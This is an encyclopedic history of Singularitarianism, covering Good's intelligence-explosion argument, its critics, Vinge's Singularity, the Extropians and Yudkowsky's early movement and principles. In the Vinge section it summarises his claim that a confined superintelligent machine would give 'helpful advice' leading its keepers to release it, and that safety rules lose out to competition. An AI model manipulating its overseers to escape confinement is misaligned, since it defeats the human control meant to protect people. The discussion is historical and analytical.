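# Singularitarianism: the movement to bring about a safe Singularity, and its ties to the campaign against death

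## What are the Singularity, transhumanism and immortalism?

Singularitarianism is a movement that grew out of American transhumanism in the 1990s. Its members believe that people could create minds of greater than human intelligence, either machines or enhanced humans, and that the arrival of such minds would change the world beyond what people can now predict. They call this event the Singularity, and they hold that anyone who sees it coming should work to make sure humanity survives it and benefits from it. Many Singularitarians have also wanted to end involuntary death, and many campaigners against death have looked to the Singularity for a way to do it. The two causes share people, organisations and arguments, though someone can hold either view without the other.

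The main idea is about thirty years older than the movement, and it comes from a British statistician.

### Good's argument

Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. From that definition he reasoned as follows:

1. Suppose that people build such a machine.
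2. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine is better at designing machines than people are, and can design one better than itself, since people designed it.
4. The new machine is in the same position, and so is its successor. The result is a run of improvements, an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop this condition. Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that an explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Yet the 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival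 depends on building the machine early, and Good thought it more likely than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century. The movement inherited both his wish to have the machine soon and his fear that it might kill everyone.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stated the argument as three premises, which shows where critics could attack it. He uses "AI" for a system of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each is qualified by "absent defeaters", which covers disasters such as a nuclear war, as well as a decision to stop developing AI.

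The middle premise holds only if people can extend the method that produces AI. Simulating a human brain neuron by neuron might produce a machine with human-level intelligence, but a more accurate simulation would not be more intelligent. Chalmers thinks machine learning or artificial evolution would be easier to extend.

Good's reasoning supports the last premise. Let δ be the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and whoever built it. If every system at least δ smarter than its maker can build a system at least δ smarter than itself, intelligence increases by at least δ each time and eventually reaches the level of AI++. This step assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising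 one for an opponent to deny.

### The premise that people doubt

In Chalmers's example, a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The improvements never stop, but the total gain is only about 21 percent, far too little to count as an intelligence explosion. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater skill at design.

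A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the same point with growth rates. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its current level, growth is exponential. If the rate is proportional only to the logarithm of that level, intelligence at time T grows like T log T, barely faster than linear growth. Smarter machines improve themselves faster than duller ones in both cases, so Good's feedback loop is present in both, but only the exponential case is an "intelligence explosion". The post compares machine design with chess, where returns to extra computing power diminish, and concludes that Good was not justified in writing "unquestionably".

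The philosopher David Thorstad has pressed the objection furthest. As Harris explains in *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad begins by observing that ideas get harder to find. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity roughly every two years, only by using far more money and labour. By the estimate he uses, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He adds that hardware gains do not produce equal gains in intelligence. The best circuits held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also argues, against Chalmers, that the evidence for proportionality is local. Alan Turing was somewhat better at design than the average person and helped to invent the computer, which shows that a small difference in ability sometimes has a large effect, but the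 argument needs this to hold at every step.

Thorstad's figures come from a period when humans did the research, and faster chips did not increase the number of researchers. In an intelligence explosion, progress in AI would itself enlarge the research workforce. The argument of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and twenty others, depends on this difference. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, while copies of a capable enough system could add the equivalent of millions. The paper cites Anthropic's report that its systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

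The paper also quantifies the doubted premise using r, the returns to research effort, according to Dong Jing (董静) in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. When r is above 1, each round of progress creates enough new research capacity to speed up the next. Historical data from three subfields of AI research give central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9. If those returns persist after full automation, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so that advances that now take a year would take about five weeks.

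Both of those conditions are uncertain. The paper's signatories list limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns as things that could slow or prevent an explosion, as InfoCom reports in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The essay *Lossy self-improvement*, in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that AI models will become central to building their successors, but that more computing power and more agents will also bring more loss and repetition, so progress will look closer to linear in hindsight. People can now partly measure whether the premise holds. The estimates so far are inconclusive, though they favour Good more than a sceptic in 2010 would have guessed.

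### Vinge's Singularity

The word "singularity" reached a wide public through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. In the column, he compared the arrival of greater than human intelligence, a transition that nobody can see through, to the centre of a black hole. He also complained, as a novelist, that an author now needed a nuclear war to hold progress back in order to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead.

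Ten years later Vinge gave the idea its standard statement at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected people to have the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that the event would surprise him if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it:

- a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
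- a large computer network that "wakes up", together with its users;
- links between humans and computers so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Only the first is the machine Good had in mind. Vinge thought the human routes, which he called intelligence amplification, were probably easier because they would build on minds that already work. He had also hoped they would be safer, but admitted he could not show it. Amplified individuals might form a "sinister elite", and human minds have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition that a machine built from scratch might lack.

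Vinge credited the word to a conversation, recalled by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still meant ordinary progress, only faster, while he himself considered the superhuman mind the essence of the Singularity.

He was gloomy about what would follow. Humanity might go extinct, and even that was perhaps not the most frightening possibility, since people might instead survive and be treated as humans now treat animals. He did not think governments could prevent it, because every advance in automation is so advantageous that banning it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also thought that confining the machine would fail, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would in time find "helpful advice" that led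 them to let it out. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

Vinge wrote that people still have some influence over how the Singularity begins. As "the initiators", they can set its initial conditions, much as a small push starts an avalanche, even if nobody can be sure which push is right. That idea covers almost all of the early Singularitarian programme, though Vinge did not found a movement on it.

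Vinge also wrote that the Singularity might never happen. If the software proved too hard to write, or if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s. Good's forecast for the twentieth century has failed, but Vinge's runs until 2030.

### Three meanings under one word

Vinge's paper starts from accelerating progress, defines the Singularity by superhuman intelligence, and concludes that human models of the future must fail. Later writers took up these three ideas separately but called each of them the Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the movement's chief theorist, distinguished them in a 2007 essay for the blog of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and gave a modest and a strong claim for each.

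Good proposed the idea of an *intelligence explosion*. In its modest form, minds that improve intelligence can use the improved intelligence to improve it again. In its strong form, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until superintelligence appears.

The *event horizon* version of the Singularity is Vinge's. Its modest claim is that a world with smarter than human minds in it will be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that such a world is absolutely unpredictable, because you can't know what a smarter mind will do without being as smart yourself, just as you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move.

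*Accelerating change*, which Yudkowsky associates mainly with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is the idea that new technology speeds up further progress, so the next decades will bring more change than the last ones did. This doesn't require a superhuman mind. In the strong version, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict roughly when a given technology will arrive.

The strong claims conflict, although the modest ones support one another. Extending today's curve of computing power to 2099 means predicting past the event horizon and assuming that superhuman designers would work at the pace of human ones. The difference also matters in practice. If progress is smooth and predictable, a sensible person might simply try to live long enough to see the results, but if a single machine sets off an intelligence explosion, almost everything depends on that machine's goals.

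Chalmers adds a *speed explosion*, which he distinguishes from Good's intelligence explosion. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and the workers are themselves programs running on the computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed would become infinite after four years, which would be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Infinite speed is physically impossible, but Chalmers thinks that speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human range.

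Even careful writers mix up the meanings. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, says that later authors, citing Vinge and Kurzweil, called Good's explosion the Singularity. By Yudkowsky's own account, that is wrong about both men. Some enthusiasts also challenged the horizon. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated it with Vinge on the Extropians' email list, under Hal Finney's subject line "Are posthumans understandable?" In a note for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), two economists complain that people also use "recursive self-improvement", the current term for the feedback loop, with very different definitions.

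### Transhumanism and the campaign against death

*Transhumanism* is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, including those on intelligence, health and lifespan. A transhumanist need not expect a Singularity and may expect only gradual advances, such as better medicine.

*Extropianism* was an early, mostly libertarian school of transhumanism that formed around the philosopher Max More and his Extropy Institute. "Extropy" was coined to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. People interested in superintelligence and people interested in living forever met on the Extropians' email list, and the two groups often overlapped.

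*Immortalism* is the view that involuntary death is an evil that technology can and should end. Most immortalists would let people choose to die. The view also doesn't imply that fatal accidents would become impossible.

*Cryonics* is the practice of storing a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. Nobody has revived such a person or knows how to, so cryonics is a bet on future technology. A superintelligence is an obvious candidate to develop that technology.

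*Uploading* means copying or moving a person's mind into a computer. It would free the mind from an ageing body and allow backups. Chalmers asks whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. The second question is more awkward for immortalists, who want to go on living themselves and may not be satisfied if only a copy survives.

Vinge had already linked these hopes to the Singularity in 1993, when he listed immortality, or at least a life as long as the universe can last, among the things that the best possible Singularity would bring. But he argued that a mind that never grows cannot live forever in any worthwhile sense, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. If it does grow, it will eventually become so large that it has little fellow-feeling with the person it began as. Endless life may therefore require changes so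 deep that it is unclear whether the original person would still be the one living it.

Chalmers points out that an explosion in one ability leads to an explosion in another only if the two are correlated. Programming skill might build on itself, and scientific skill might plausibly rise with it, but that connection needs its own argument. A cure for ageing also depends on experiments in living bodies, which may not go faster just because the experimenter thinks faster.

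### Who counts as a Singularitarian?

People can expect the Singularity without entirely wanting it, as Vinge did when he wrote of it with both awe and dread. They can also welcome it but do nothing to bring it about. The word "Singularitarian" has covered more than one of these attitudes. It first meant someone who believed in the Singularity, and was then adopted by the activists who gave the movement its programme. Kurzweil later gave the word a more personal meaning.

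| Sense | A Singularitarian is someone who … | Main users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believer | believes that a Singularity will happen | Extropians of the early 1990s |
| Activist | works to bring about a Singularity that benefits humanity | Yudkowsky and the circle around the Singularity Institute |
| Reflective | understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life | Kurzweil and his readers, from 2005 |

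## How did a word for believers become a movement of activists?

"Singularitarian" was one of many words that a small circle of Californian transhumanists coined for themselves. In 1988 Max More, an Englishman who had moved to Los Angeles to study philosophy, and Tom Bell, a lawyer who went by the name Tom Morrow, started a magazine called *Extropy*. Krieger, Forste and colleagues write in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* that many readers found it matched ideas they already held but had no name for. In the early 1990s More and Morrow founded a non-profit, the Extropy Institute, which ran an email list and, from 1994, conferences.

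### The Extropians

The group was still tiny when the British newspaper *The Observer* made it a cover story. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, reported about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people who checked the mailing list. The institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment, and More admitted it was just scraping by. McClellan thought the real meeting place was the mailing list, where the most committed members posted long transhumanist tracts every night.

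Members often took new names as a first step towards changing themselves. Max More had been Max O'Connor, and others called themselves Mark Plus and Jay Prime Positive. Members had a greeting, "Upward and Outward!", and a handshake in which two people linked hands and reached for the sky. Jay Prime Positive's version ended with a leap.

The Extropians also had their own dictionary. According to More (2001), Morrow coined "extropy" and More himself coined "Extropian", both in 1988. "Deathism" meant beliefs that glorify or accept death. "Disasterbation" meant idly fantasising about catastrophes without asking how likely they are or how to prevent them. A gathering of Extropians was a "hubris". More's definition of an Extropian includes someone who seeks to live indefinitely, so the wish to escape death was part of the identity from the start. Many members had come to the group through cryonics.

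The group shared five principles: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Members remembered the initials as "Best do it so!". The last principle reflected the group's free-market politics. For example, More told McClellan that people would use the oceans and the air more rationally if someone owned them.

McClellan wrote to entertain and picked out the oddest people and remarks, though he also noted that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas. The list was more serious than the handshakes suggest. *a double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names among the list's prominent members the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and three people often suspected of inventing Bitcoin.

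### What the first Singularitarians believed

Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian". The usual date given is 1991, which fits More's dictionary, where another of Plus's coinages is dated June 1991. But the dictionary doesn't confirm the date, because it omits "Singularitarian". When More updated it in December 2001, he mentioned the word as an obvious one he had yet to add.

Yudkowsky later found a definition in circulation that described a Singularitarian as someone who "advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history". This definition requires a belief and perhaps a willingness to argue for it, but it doesn't require building anything.

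The Extropians' own forecast shows why belief might have seemed enough. As Krieger and colleagues explain, the most common guess for the near edge of the Singularity was about 2035, and the main argument for such a date was a calculation from 1998:

- A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 synapses that can fire up to 1,000 times a second, which gives 10¹⁷ bits per second.
- A 300 MHz chip handles about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits per second, and a company could buy a hundred computers for the cost of one engineer, so the same money bought about 2 × 10¹² bits per second.
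- The brain was therefore ahead by a factor of about 50,000. If computers doubled their performance for the price every two years, they would close the gap in sixteen doublings, or 32 years.

The calculation equates raw speed with intelligence, which is its obvious weakness. It also leaves readers with nothing to do, since the computer industry would produce the Singularity on schedule whether or not anyone believed in it.

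### "As fast as possible"

Eliezer Yudkowsky came to the subject as a teenager, through Vinge's fiction. In the message *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled borrowing *True Names* from the library and reading Vinge's remark that history would reach a point where "extrapolation breaks down". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

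A few months later, on 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky announced an essay to the Extropians, "Staring into the Singularity". His announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1996), said that the essay tried to convey how incomprehensible a smarter mind would be, and that discussing life after the Singularity was futile. Yet the essay's "Interim Meaning of Life" was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. Someone who cannot know what lies beyond the Singularity has no obvious reason to hurry towards it. Yudkowsky was seventeen, and he had not yet made the goal of reaching the Singularity conditional on what the new mind would want.

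Within two weeks he was thinking about publicity. *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (Twirlip of Greymist, 1996) quotes him proposing that they avoid the word "Extropian" unless they needed it, because they were "packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". So he had begun to separate the cause from the Extropians more than two years before he launched an organisation for it.

### The debate of September 1998

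The Extropians had meanwhile talked a great deal about the Singularity without settling what it was. The economist Robin Hanson tried to force a closer examination. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that he invited 34 people, including I. J. Good, to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

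One dispute was over whether people could understand posthuman minds at all. Many members often said that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect, which makes the attempt look hopeless. Finney (1998) pointed out that insects cope well with humans. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but it instinctively treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct. Fleas and cockroaches thrive around people. People might likewise predict some simple facts about posthumans, perhaps from general principles of selection and evolution, without following their thoughts.

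Two other members doubted that there was any special barrier. Damien Sullivan argued that companies and markets are already superhuman intelligences, since a firm can build a Boeing 747 even though no single person fully understands one. By that standard, the Singularity had already happened. Michael Lorrey thought of it as a horizon that recedes as people advance.

Vinge accepted that someone who became more than human might see a horizon rather than a singularity. He still preferred "singularity" because he expected a change as large as that from a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, to a human. He also thought "horizon" wrongly implied that the same person would be there throughout. The change from embryo to child, for example, is so great that calling the child an enhanced embryo seems wrong. In 1993, he had already questioned whether someone who lived forever would remain the same person.

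When Vinge restated his position, he reduced it to two claims. People could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if progress continued for some years, and the resulting progress would be qualitatively harder to understand than earlier advances. This is much weaker than claiming total unpredictability. The difference matters to anyone who wants to act, as Bostrom had noted in his comment before the open debate, because nobody can try to make the world after the Singularity a good one if knowledge of it is impossible.

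Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" and wasn't willing to defend his more dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast those changes would come.

Hanson cared most about how fast the changes would come. In *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, he wrote that most people would accept that enormous changes would happen over a billion years, while Vinge expected them within a few years. Hanson also argued against the idea that faster processors bring faster progress. Over the last hundred thousand years, progress sped up enormously while the human brain ran at the same speed. Progress hardly sped up during the twentieth century, even though computers became vastly faster.

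Finney answered that computers might have to pass a threshold before they made a difference. If their total power kept growing, he argued, it would exceed that of all human brains within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, they might then solve problems thousands or millions of times faster. He granted that society might not absorb the new ideas that fast. Hanson replied that people had always had more ideas than they could put into practice, which had long limited growth.

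Hanson then turned to "Staring into the Singularity", which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. Yudkowsky had used the model that Chalmers later named the speed explosion, in which computers take over the work of making computers faster. Hanson argued that if the speed of progress depends on humanity's total thinking power, the doubling time for hardware should have shortened as the world's population tripled after 1930, and it hadn't. If it depends on the number of people working on hardware, hiring twice as many next year should halve the doubling time, which nobody would expect.

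Sullivan added that the feedback loop already existed. Engineers use today's chips to design the next ones and could hardly do so without them. He could see why this would lead to exponential growth, but not to an explosion.

Yudkowsky gave up the model with little resistance. He said he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and that it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, improvements in intelligence rather than speed. He then gave a different reason for his confidence: "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He thought that with hardware equal to a human brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could create a mind of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

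This is a much worse argument than the one Hanson had criticised, because it rests on one young man's estimate of his own talent. But it marks the change from a forecast to a project. If the Singularity depends on someone writing the right program, hardware trends can't be used to predict when it will come, and believers who can program can work on bringing it about.

Vinge was less certain. He thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden change arising from many small distributed systems, but the second most likely was no Singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage such complex software.

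Hanson had wanted to discuss only Vinge's concept, so that "Singularity" would stop meaning different things to different people. Yudkowsky disagreed in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*. He wrote that Vinge had noticed the Singularity, not invented it, and that the real subject was "*Earth's* Singularity". He soon used the same distinction between an idea and a coming event to define "Singularitarian".

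### Yudkowsky asks for the word

By early 1999, list members already connected the word with Yudkowsky. In February, he mentioned in *Becoming adverbs* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that he still had a message from another member, Mitchell Porter, containing the phrase "Yudkowskian Singularitarian".

In an account preserved on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky said that Plus had coined the word but hadn't done much with it. When Yudkowsky decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for "ownership of the word", and Plus agreed. Yudkowsky doesn't date the request, but he was using the name for an organised group by April 1999.

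*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), the movement's founding text, redefined both halves of the word. The ending "-arian" now meant an active advocate rather than a believer, and "Singularity" referred to the future event rather than to the idea of it. A Singularitarian was now "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Someone who only wrote persuasive articles about the Singularity had been a good example of a Singularitarian under the old definition, but now the articles counted only if they made the event more likely.

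In September 2000 another enthusiast, John Smart, asked for a vote on changing "Singularitarians" to "Singularians", and a third member jokingly proposed "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, told the third member to wash out his mouth with soap and denied that he had authority over any other Singularitarian. In another reply he added that Singularitarians cared about the physical event, not the people who promoted it. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* records later uses of the word that drop the activism, and a suggestion by Yudkowsky, perhaps a joke, that those who kept to his sense call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

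### A list for people who would do something

The movement's first institution was another mailing list, which opened on 11 April 1999. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list its parent and repeated three complaints about that older list: members didn't discuss what to do now, none of them had the resources to do anything, and there were too many poor posts. The new list existed to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible" by pooling time, brains, influence and money.

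Yudkowsky approved each member himself. Singularitarians had plenty of brains but little money, so he said openly that he would relax the standard of dedication for "any random millionaire" who thought he or she might be interested. Members didn't have to post, but two days before the launch, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Singularitarians policy* that there would be no "lurkers", "only Singularitarians".

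More surprisingly, he barred members from discussing whether a future was desirable in principle. They could discuss philosophy, ethics or morality only briefly, when someone objected to a specific proposal for immediate action or suggested principles worth popularising. He sent such questions back to the Extropians. The rule makes sense for a group that already agrees on its goal and wants to get on with the work, but it left the people most eager to hasten the Singularity with no regular place on their own list to discuss whether they should.

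Yudkowsky also devised a scale of "shock levels", which ranked people by the future technologies they could contemplate without being dazzled or frightened. Level 0 covers everyday technology, level 1 covers virtual reality and living to a hundred, and level 2 covers medical immortality and travel between the planets. Level 3 includes nanotechnology, uploading and human-level AI, and level 4 is the Singularity. He thought it was hard to introduce people to ideas more than one level above their own. He named his mailing list SL4 after the scale, and set it up for people who were already at level 4 and wanted to discuss the details.

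On this scale, an end to death from disease and old age ranks two levels below the Singularity. The Extropians had made living indefinitely part of what it meant to be an Extropian, but SL4's intended readers saw it as an idea that an ordinary science-fiction fan could already take in.

### The plan and the institute

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a long document on how to reach the Singularity in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he called it an "interventionist timeline" because he was describing how to change the future rather than predicting it. He wanted the project finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. These were deadlines rather than the dates he thought most likely, and he set them because he feared that nanotechnological weapons would otherwise come first and destroy humanity.

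The plan had four main parts:

1. Programmers would develop the basic architecture of an AI in the open, as volunteers had done with the Linux operating system, because no single team could afford the work.
2. Companies would use this AI to make software cheaper and more reliable, and the profits would create an industry that improved it further.
3. The result would be a "seed AI", less intelligent than a human at first but able to redesign itself repeatedly until it became more intelligent than any human.
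4. A non-profit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the first prototype and the final project.

Yudkowsky expected the institute to start with one or two full-time developers and eventually depend on Silicon Valley millionaires. He also expected opposition. He wrote that the safest route relied on few people outside technology circles hearing about the Singularity or believing in it, and he doubted this would last. If lawmakers obstructed the work, the open-source project might have to move to Australia or China.

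Most of this was out of date within months. In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins. In a note added to the plan, he explained that a better understanding of seed AI had made him think it might need fewer resources. The institute therefore no longer planned to work in the open. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages, and it might not need the AI industry. On his website, Yudkowsky has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

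On its early tax forms, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals stay beneficial to people. Non-profits file these forms after the year they cover, so the word may reflect his thinking in 2001 rather than in the summer the institute was founded. The mailing list's April 1999 charter had mentioned only speed.

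## What did the Singularitarian Principles ask of a follower?

The charter of April 1999 explained the new list's purpose but did not define who counted as a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky tried to do that in *The Singularitarian Principles*, a set of nine principles with a short essay on each. It is dated 1 January 2000, the day he announced his plan for reaching the Singularity, but parts of it are later. In October 2000 he recommended it to another Extropian but, after looking through it again, added that it needed revision. He revised it in April 2001.

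Yudkowsky didn't mark what he had changed. The passages on Friendly AI are almost certainly among the later ones, because he calls Friendly AI a new invention that had complicated his views. He had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be super-ethical, and that people would recognize its ethics as kindness and love. When he revised the text, he still thought the first claim was probably true but listed the second as unknown. His argument for hurrying shows little sign of this doubt. On his home page, he now asks visitors to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions."

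### The four definitions

In an earlier draft, Yudkowsky tried to make every principle an exact test that would work even for a Singularitarian AI, but most needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting. He kept four as parts of the definition and used the other five to describe what most Singularitarians believed. People could reject most of the principles and still call themselves Singularitarians, though someone who rejected all of them was "almost certainly not a Singularitarian".

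The principle called Singularity requires very little of a follower. A follower could expect only rapid economic growth that ended poverty and hunger, or the conversion of the whole planet into tiny computers, with everyone uploaded into private paradises. Yudkowsky thought that followers with either expectation should probably divide their efforts in about the same way. He cared more about how the idea affected the person who held it. Someone who keeps imagining the most intelligent mind possible, he wrote, begins to imitate it and to treat parts of their own personality as human quirks to remove, counteract or use. This is a claim about psychology, and it is hard to see how anyone could use it to tell a Singularitarian from other people.

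Activism is easier to apply. Yudkowsky put rough numbers on it:

- helping when an opportunity turns up counts as 25 percent;
- looking for opportunities counts as 50 percent;
- full-scale planning and creating opportunities counts as 80 percent.

He didn't say what would count as 100 percent. The scale measures will and dedication rather than results, since not everyone has the time or talent to plan. He accepted that activism might consist of "waiting for something to do" for the moment, and hoped the Singularity Institute would soon change that.

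Yudkowsky also chose words that would push people to act. In March 1999, while discussing slogans for an Extropian T-shirt, he argued that anyone who wore "We will do it before our parents die of old age" would feel obliged to go out and do it. So the wish to save particular people from ageing was already a reason to hurry before he wrote the principles.

The principle of Ultratechnology holds that the Singularity is a natural event that people bring about with technology. Yudkowsky's test was that anything you do by pressing a button is technology, and anything you do by chanting a spell is magic. Under this principle, a brilliant new philosophy of life can't produce greater than human intelligence, because that requires better hardware, in a computer or in a brain. The principle also rules out a Singularity that destiny will deliver whatever people do. Believers in a religious apocalypse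 could still join if they kept their beliefs out of the engineering.

### Why a private Singularity doesn't count

The principle of globalism separates Singularitarians from people who want the Singularity only for themselves. Yudkowsky described a woman who believes that the first person to upload her mind will win everything and shut out the rest of humanity, and wants to be that person. She is trying to cause a Singularity, but he called her a "posthumanist" rather than a Singularitarian. Similarly, he argued, someone who wants liberty only for himself isn't a libertarian, because he could just as well support a dictatorship with himself in charge.

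Followers didn't have to be altruists under this principle. Many transhumanists held a philosophy of rational selfishness, and Yudkowsky was careful not to shut them out. A follower could be "in it for the godhood", as long as they believed godhood was open to everyone else. They could believe that the first group to build an AI would control the universe, but only if they were willing to let another Singularitarian build it. They could even believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity, as long as they expected to die too.

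As that last case shows, the principle stops followers from escaping a fate they impose on others, but it doesn't require them to ask those others first, so a person who was ready to die along with everyone else would satisfy it.

Yudkowsky doubted that a Singularity could favour some people over others, because he thought the forces involved would be too large for differences between humans to matter. But he also wrote that a Friendly AI might respect each individual's choices. A machine that can tell one person's wishes from another's could also favour one of them, so the danger he doubted seems real. He still made Globalism part of the definition, for a practical reason. If people who wanted a private Singularity took over the name, he wrote, critics would call Singularitarians Nazis and would be correct.

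### How followers should think and cooperate

Under the principle of Intelligence, Yudkowsky gave what he called his ultimate reason for being a Singularitarian. He argued that everyone in the past who tried to settle the deepest questions got them wrong because they lacked arguments discovered later, and that people alive now are probably in the same position. He concluded that it makes sense to create a mind that can find the missing arguments. This is a good reason to want a wiser mind to exist, but it doesn't show that such a mind would use its wisdom to benefit people.

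Under the same principle, followers should keep their sense of humour and never excuse muddled thinking because it serves the cause. Yudkowsky admitted that he might be a fanatic but promised not to be a stupid one.

Independence means treating the Singularity as a personal goal, one a Singularitarian would keep pursuing even if all the others died. Nobody has authority over the others unless they choose to grant it. Yudkowsky imagined Alice, who has money, giving a million dollars to Bob, who has a plan, and Bob hiring Carol, who has the skill to write an AI. Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because all three are using one another to reach their own goals. Yudkowsky warned that this principle might reflect his own philosophy more than the other principles did, and that it "remains to be seen" how well it would work in practice.

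### The argument for hurrying

The principle of Solidarity contains what Yudkowsky called the survivalist reason to be a Singularitarian. With the details that he gave under Nonsuppression and in *The Plan to Singularity*, the argument runs like this:

1. Sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence.
2. At the current pace the superweapon will come first, because nanotechnology will arrive before AI and lead to a war that could kill everyone.
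3. Humanity has a better chance with a superintelligence than with a superweapon.
4. Delaying these technologies would fail, or would drive the work underground.
5. With enough effort, people can build an AI before nanotechnology arrives.
6. So people should create a superintelligence as fast as possible.

Yudkowsky argued that the choice is between a superweapon and a superintelligence. If humanity survives another thousand years, he wrote, someone will tamper with brains or build an AI whatever safeguards exist, and within a million years evolution would produce superintelligence anyway. That is plausible, but something that may take a thousand years is no reason to hurry. The choice also leaves out the possibility that the superintelligence is itself the superweapon. Yudkowsky admitted, too, that no fate he could imagine for intelligent species, from complete success to complete failure,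 was consistent with the lack of any visible sign of other civilisations.

The urgency therefore has to come from nanotechnology, which here means machines that can build almost anything molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's prediction of 2015, published in a 1995 magazine article. He first gave even odds of its arrival by 2012, then moved the date to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He chose AI because uploading was too far behind to catch up, while a determined project might bring AI forward by ten years.

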